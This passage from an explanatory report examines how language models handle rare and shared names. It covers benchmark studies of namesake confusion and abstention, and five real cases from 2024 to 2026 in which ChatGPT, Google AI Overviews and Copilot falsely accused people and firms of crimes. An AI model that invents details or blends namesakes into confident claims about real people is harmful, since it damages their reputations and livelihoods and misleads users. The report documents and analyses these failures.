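All four models could find the answer in a single passage, as the first column shows, and their scores dropped only when namesakes appeared together, so poor reading isn't the main cause. Size doesn't explain the differences between models either, since the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 72.4 per cent without a warning, easily beating the much larger Qwen model.

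The test counts every reply that misses all the answers as a failure, but some of these replies are more useful than others. Pham and colleagues read up to 100 of them per model. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99 per cent, often noting that several people had the name and asking which one the user meant, which is the most useful of the responses they found. Gemma declined in 92 per cent, but simply wrote that it lacked enough information, which isn't true and gives the user no hint that the name is shared. Qwen declined in only 8 per cent and often gave one person's answer without mentioning the others.

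Pham and colleagues also conclude that models generally do better when there are more than four answers, because a conflict between two or three is easier to miss. Their table supports this only modestly. Without a warning, six of the 11 models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same.

The George Washington question includes no clue about which man the user means. A question that mentions peat should be easier, because the model can match that description to one of several passages. When Chen and colleagues supplied the right page, the model had no competing pages to reject, so those results don't test this ability.

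All the models in these tests of mixed documents date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. But *Who Gets Named* found that models still differed on requests about the Irish market.

### Documents that don't contain the answer

For a rare entity, a search often returns pages that are related to the question but don't answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this problem from a model's failure to read the pages correctly. It calls documents sufficient if they support a plausible answer, even a wrong one, so a system can check them without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of sufficiency matched human labels on 93 per cent of 115 test examples.

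Shared names show a limit of this definition. If one passage says that Mia from New York plays basketball and another says that Mia from California plays volleyball, Joren and colleagues count them as sufficient for the question of which sport Mia plays, because they answer it for either woman. A page about one person can also be sufficient when the expected answer is about someone else with the same name. The swimmer's page is therefore sufficient for "Where was Ruth Palmer born?" but not for "Where was Ruth Palmer, the peat surveyor, born?" A model that received only that page should abstain from the second question unless it remembers the answer.

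Models abstained less when they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent, although a model that declines every question is probably responding to its instructions more than to gaps in its knowledge. GPT-4o's share fell only slightly, from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent.

Some of this decline is desirable, because the documents answered some of the questions. But Joren and colleagues found that when the documents were insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, though Claude was more cautious than GPT-4o and Gemini. The models still answered between 35 and 62 per cent of these questions correctly, partly from memory and partly by guessing. Many of the questions required combining facts about well-documented subjects. A model has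 less to remember about a peat surveyor, so it is presumably less likely to be right without a sufficient document.

Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions that models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 per cent. Abstaining whenever the documents were insufficient would have lost many correct answers. Models trained on examples that end in "I don't know" still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

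Leung and colleagues give examples of specific errors caused by loosely related passages. One question asked which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium. The answer wasn't in the documents, but some of the top passages mentioned New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange". Another asked how much money Green Fields Co. had raised in December 2018. The passages covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. The second error is harder to notice because it looks like a careful negative finding. A system might similarly answer that the surveyor never published anything, when its search had merely found no publications.

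A search that returns nothing may be safer than one that returns a few weak matches. Jung and Gonen think that chatbots with web search do better on PhantomBench's invented names because the search returns no matches. They warn that a search for a rare real name may return a few matches and the model may still fabricate an answer. The worry is reasonable, but they did not measure whether models do better with empty results than with weak ones. They also point out that some organisations can't let a model search because of privacy, safety or cost.

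An empty search doesn't prove that something doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen expect searches in languages other than English to miss real things more often and make models abstain too much. A search would also miss a surveyor whose only records are on paper in a county archive.

### What a user could notice

The most useful check is to open the cited page and see whether it describes the right person and states the claimed fact. The table shows what to look for with each kind of search result, using the peat surveyor as the example. Researchers have measured only some of the likely failures.

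| What the search returns | Likely failure | What a user could notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model abstains about a real person, or answers from memory and invents details | The answer cites no page about her | Not measured; Jung and Gonen observed abstention on invented names |
| The right bearer | The model misreads the page or overlooks the fact | The cited page gives a different birthplace | Measured; GPT-3 was wrong about one time in six when the paragraph contained the answer |
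| Only a famous namesake | The model gives the swimmer's birthplace | The cited page never mentions peat | Partly measured; Chen and colleagues measured the ranking of namesakes, but not how often a wrong page led to a namesake's answer |
| Several bearers | The model blends them, or picks one without saying so | The cited pages describe people with different dates or professions | Measured by Chiang and Lee and by Pham and colleagues, on models from 2024 or earlier |
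| A passing mention | The model fills the gap with a guess, or treats silence as a "no" | The cited page names her but doesn't give the detail | Partly measured; Joren and colleagues tested insufficient documents, but not rare people in particular |

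## Reported errors about real people and companies

Models also make errors of this kind in products that people use every day, where a wrong answer can lose its subject money or damage their reputation. Complaints, court records and news reports describe the five cases below, which date from 2024 to 2026 and all involve false accusations. Three involve Google's AI Overviews, the model-written summaries of web pages that appear with search results. The companies don't appear to have published how their systems produced these answers, so the last column is an inference from the questions, the answers and the cited pages.

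| Subject | System | What the user entered | Did it search? | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen | ChatGPT | "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" | Probably not | Invention from memory |
| Wolf River Electric, a solar company | AI Overview | The company's name and "lawsuit" | Yes | Misread documents about other companies |
| Verlagshaus24, a publisher's online shop | AI Overview | The shop's name and the German for "scam" | Yes | Confusion with a business that has a similar name |
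| Ashley MacIsaac, a musician | AI Overview | A search about him | Yes | Confusion with a man who has the same surname |
| Martin Bernklau, a journalist | Copilot | His name and location | Probably | Misread documents that he had written |

### True details in an invented crime

When Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison. He has never been accused of a crime. The privacy organisation noyb took up his case. Its *Complaint* (2025) to Norway's data protection authority points out that ChatGPT got his home town and number of sons right.

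The model may have stored something about him, but it could also have got the details right by chance. His home town is one of Norway's largest cities, so it's a reasonable guess for any Norwegian. If a model makes up stories about thousands of unknown people, a few will match real details by chance, and those stories are the most likely to alarm someone enough to complain.

According to noyb, OpenAI released a model with web search after Holmen last asked the question. The earlier model therefore probably had no documents about him to misread, and most likely invented the crime. This is unconfirmed, and the model could instead have attributed someone else's real crime to him.

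Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* describes a later test in which ChatGPT answered the same question using search. It mentioned people called Arve Holmen with businesses in Norway and added that it wasn't sure whether they were the same person, which is a good answer for a shared name.

OpenAI replied to Holmen's own complaint with a template, according to noyb. In an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports, the company said it could block certain prompts but not correct the data. This fits how models store facts, since there is no single record to edit. In the March 2025 complaint, noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model, and suggests a fine. The complaint names nobody else who saw the answer, and describes the harm as Holmen's distress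 and the risk that the story would spread.

### A real lawsuit against other companies

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has evidence of more measurable harm. In September 2024, its employees found an AI Overview with the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* confirms that the government had never sued the company.

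The overview cited four web pages, and the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) discusses each one. Two of them, a notice from the attorney general and a local news story, describe a real lawsuit against other solar businesses and never mention Wolf River. The other two are a newspaper article about hidden fees for solar panels and a customer review. Wolf River says that neither reports a lawsuit against it, but doesn't say that the newspaper article never mentions the company. If the article does mention Wolf River, that could have helped the model connect the company with the lawsuit.

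Other searches produced overviews that added Wolf River to a different lawsuit, which the attorney general filed in March 2024 against four lenders. Wolf River doesn't lend money. A likely explanation is that the search found pages about lawsuits in the same industry and state, and the model treated them as pages about Wolf River. Leung and colleagues' system made a similar error when it took the name of a stock exchange from a loosely related passage. Confusion with a namesake is unlikely, because the model added Wolf River to two separate lawsuits and none of the defendants listed in the complaint has a similar name.

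The query may have contributed to the error, because a search for "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" presupposes that a lawsuit exists. Google's autocomplete suggested that wording to people who typed the company's name. Google says these suggestions reflect real searches, so people checking the rumour may have caused autocomplete to suggest the same search to others. A Reddit user also repeated the claim about the attorney general in February 2025, and a later search could return that post as apparent support.

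Wolf River lists several customers who left or refused to sign in early March 2025. One cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false. The listed contracts and proposals total about $390,000. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The list isn't enough to confirm those figures, because it covers only nine days and gives contract prices, not profits.

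These remain allegations, and the parties have so far fought over which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court almost three months after receiving the complaint. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that this was too late and sent the case back to a Minnesota state court, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports. According to the law blog, the case is considerably stronger than some earlier suits over AI-generated statements, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial losses.

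### Names that resemble each other

The clearest case of confusion over a generic name comes from Munich. In January 2026, a search for Verlagshaus24 (roughly "publishing house 24") and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had again suggested, produced two overviews accusing the shop of dubious practices. The first listed "Medienverlag 24" ("media publisher 24") among several names the firm supposedly used to make itself harder to identify. The second described Verlagshaus24 as "also known as Medienverlag24". The judgment of the city's regional court, LG München I (2026), includes the text of both overviews.

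The two businesses have no connection. According to LG München I, none of the linked pages connected them, and the first source cited was a law firm's warning that doesn't mention the publisher. The judges relied on a sworn statement from the publisher's side, which Google did not rebut with evidence.

Google also pointed to negative customer reviews of the publisher, some about subscriptions that customers had paid for but not received. The court said that anonymous reviews don't prove such claims, and that none of them supported the accusation that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. The overviews may therefore have combined complaints about one business with a warning about another, much as models in experiments blend people who share a name.

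The similar names are a plausible cause, and the phrase "also known as" is hard to explain without some confusion about identity. But in the Wolf River case, an overview attached another company's troubles to a firm with a quite different name. Both Munich searches also included the word "scam", which could have brought up the warning whatever the shop was called.

The publisher's lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and told the lawyers to use an online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar text. Later overviews warned users not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, which leaves open whether the model had begun to read the pages correctly or had received a specific fix.

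In May 2026, the court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that users could check the linked pages. The judges answered that Google could also compare its overviews with those pages, and that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. A Google spokesperson quoted in Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) said that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that the company planned to appeal.

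The evidence about the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is weaker. A Google AI Overview falsely described him as a convicted sex offender, so the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled his concert in December 2025. The First Nation later apologised for relying on an AI-assisted search that "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you" (quoted in Stoddard, 2026, *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*).

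The technology site Gadget Review attributes the error to confusion with a convicted man who has the same surname, and MacIsaac also describes it as mistaken identity in Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled*. Nobody has established how the overview came about. MacIsaac has won Canada's Juno music award three times, so if the explanation is right, the model gave a well-known man the record of someone less famous, and being the best-known person with a name doesn't necessarily prevent a mix-up.

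MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station. He is asking for $1.5 million.

### A reporter mistaken for the people he wrote about

A model can make false claims about a person without confusing them with someone who has a similar name. In 2024, the German journalist Martin Bernklau entered his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see what it would do with his articles. Copilot falsely described him as a criminal whose crimes included child abuse. Bernklau had spent years reporting on trials, and Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) explains that Copilot blamed him for the crimes in the cases he had covered.

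That explanation is convincing but still an inference. A court report puts the journalist's name above an account of somebody else's crime. A model that connects a name with nearby text will connect the reporter with the crime, and many articles by the same reporter will repeat the pattern. An unusual name might make this worse, because a search for it would return mostly the reporter's own court reports, while a search for a common name would also return pages about other people.

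Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person had written the accusations. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the claims disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned a few days later. The cause of a false answer may therefore remain after the answer disappears.

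### Why incidents are hard to count

These cases show that models produce false statements about little-known people and firms in ordinary use, and that other people act on them. Benchmarks can't provide evidence like Wolf River's list of cancelled contracts. But five cases can't show whether such errors occur once in a hundred answers or once in a million, because nobody knows how many questions people asked about comparable subjects or how many wrong answers went unnoticed.

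The errors that become public are also unusual. Holmen and Bernklau found theirs because they looked themselves up, and all five cases involve accusations serious enough to justify a complaint. If a chatbot gave the wrong birthplace for Ruth Palmer, the peat surveyor, she is dead and couldn't object, and a user with no other source would believe it. Lists of incidents therefore contain many accusations of crime and few wrong dates, though wrong dates are probably far more common.

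Incident databases have the same bias because they depend on publicity. The AI Incident Database's entry *Martin Bernklau* links his case to three reports. The OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) has an AI-generated summary and a notice that the incident monitor's information doesn't represent the OECD's official views. A rise in such entries could mean that models make more errors, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

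Researchers also cannot tell from an incident whether a more distinctive name would have prevented the error, because each firm or person appears under only one name. They could test this for Verlagshaus24 by replacing the shop's name with an unusual one throughout the pages that the overview cited, then asking the same model about both versions many times. If the model merged the two businesses just as often under the unusual name, the resemblance between the names would not be the cause.
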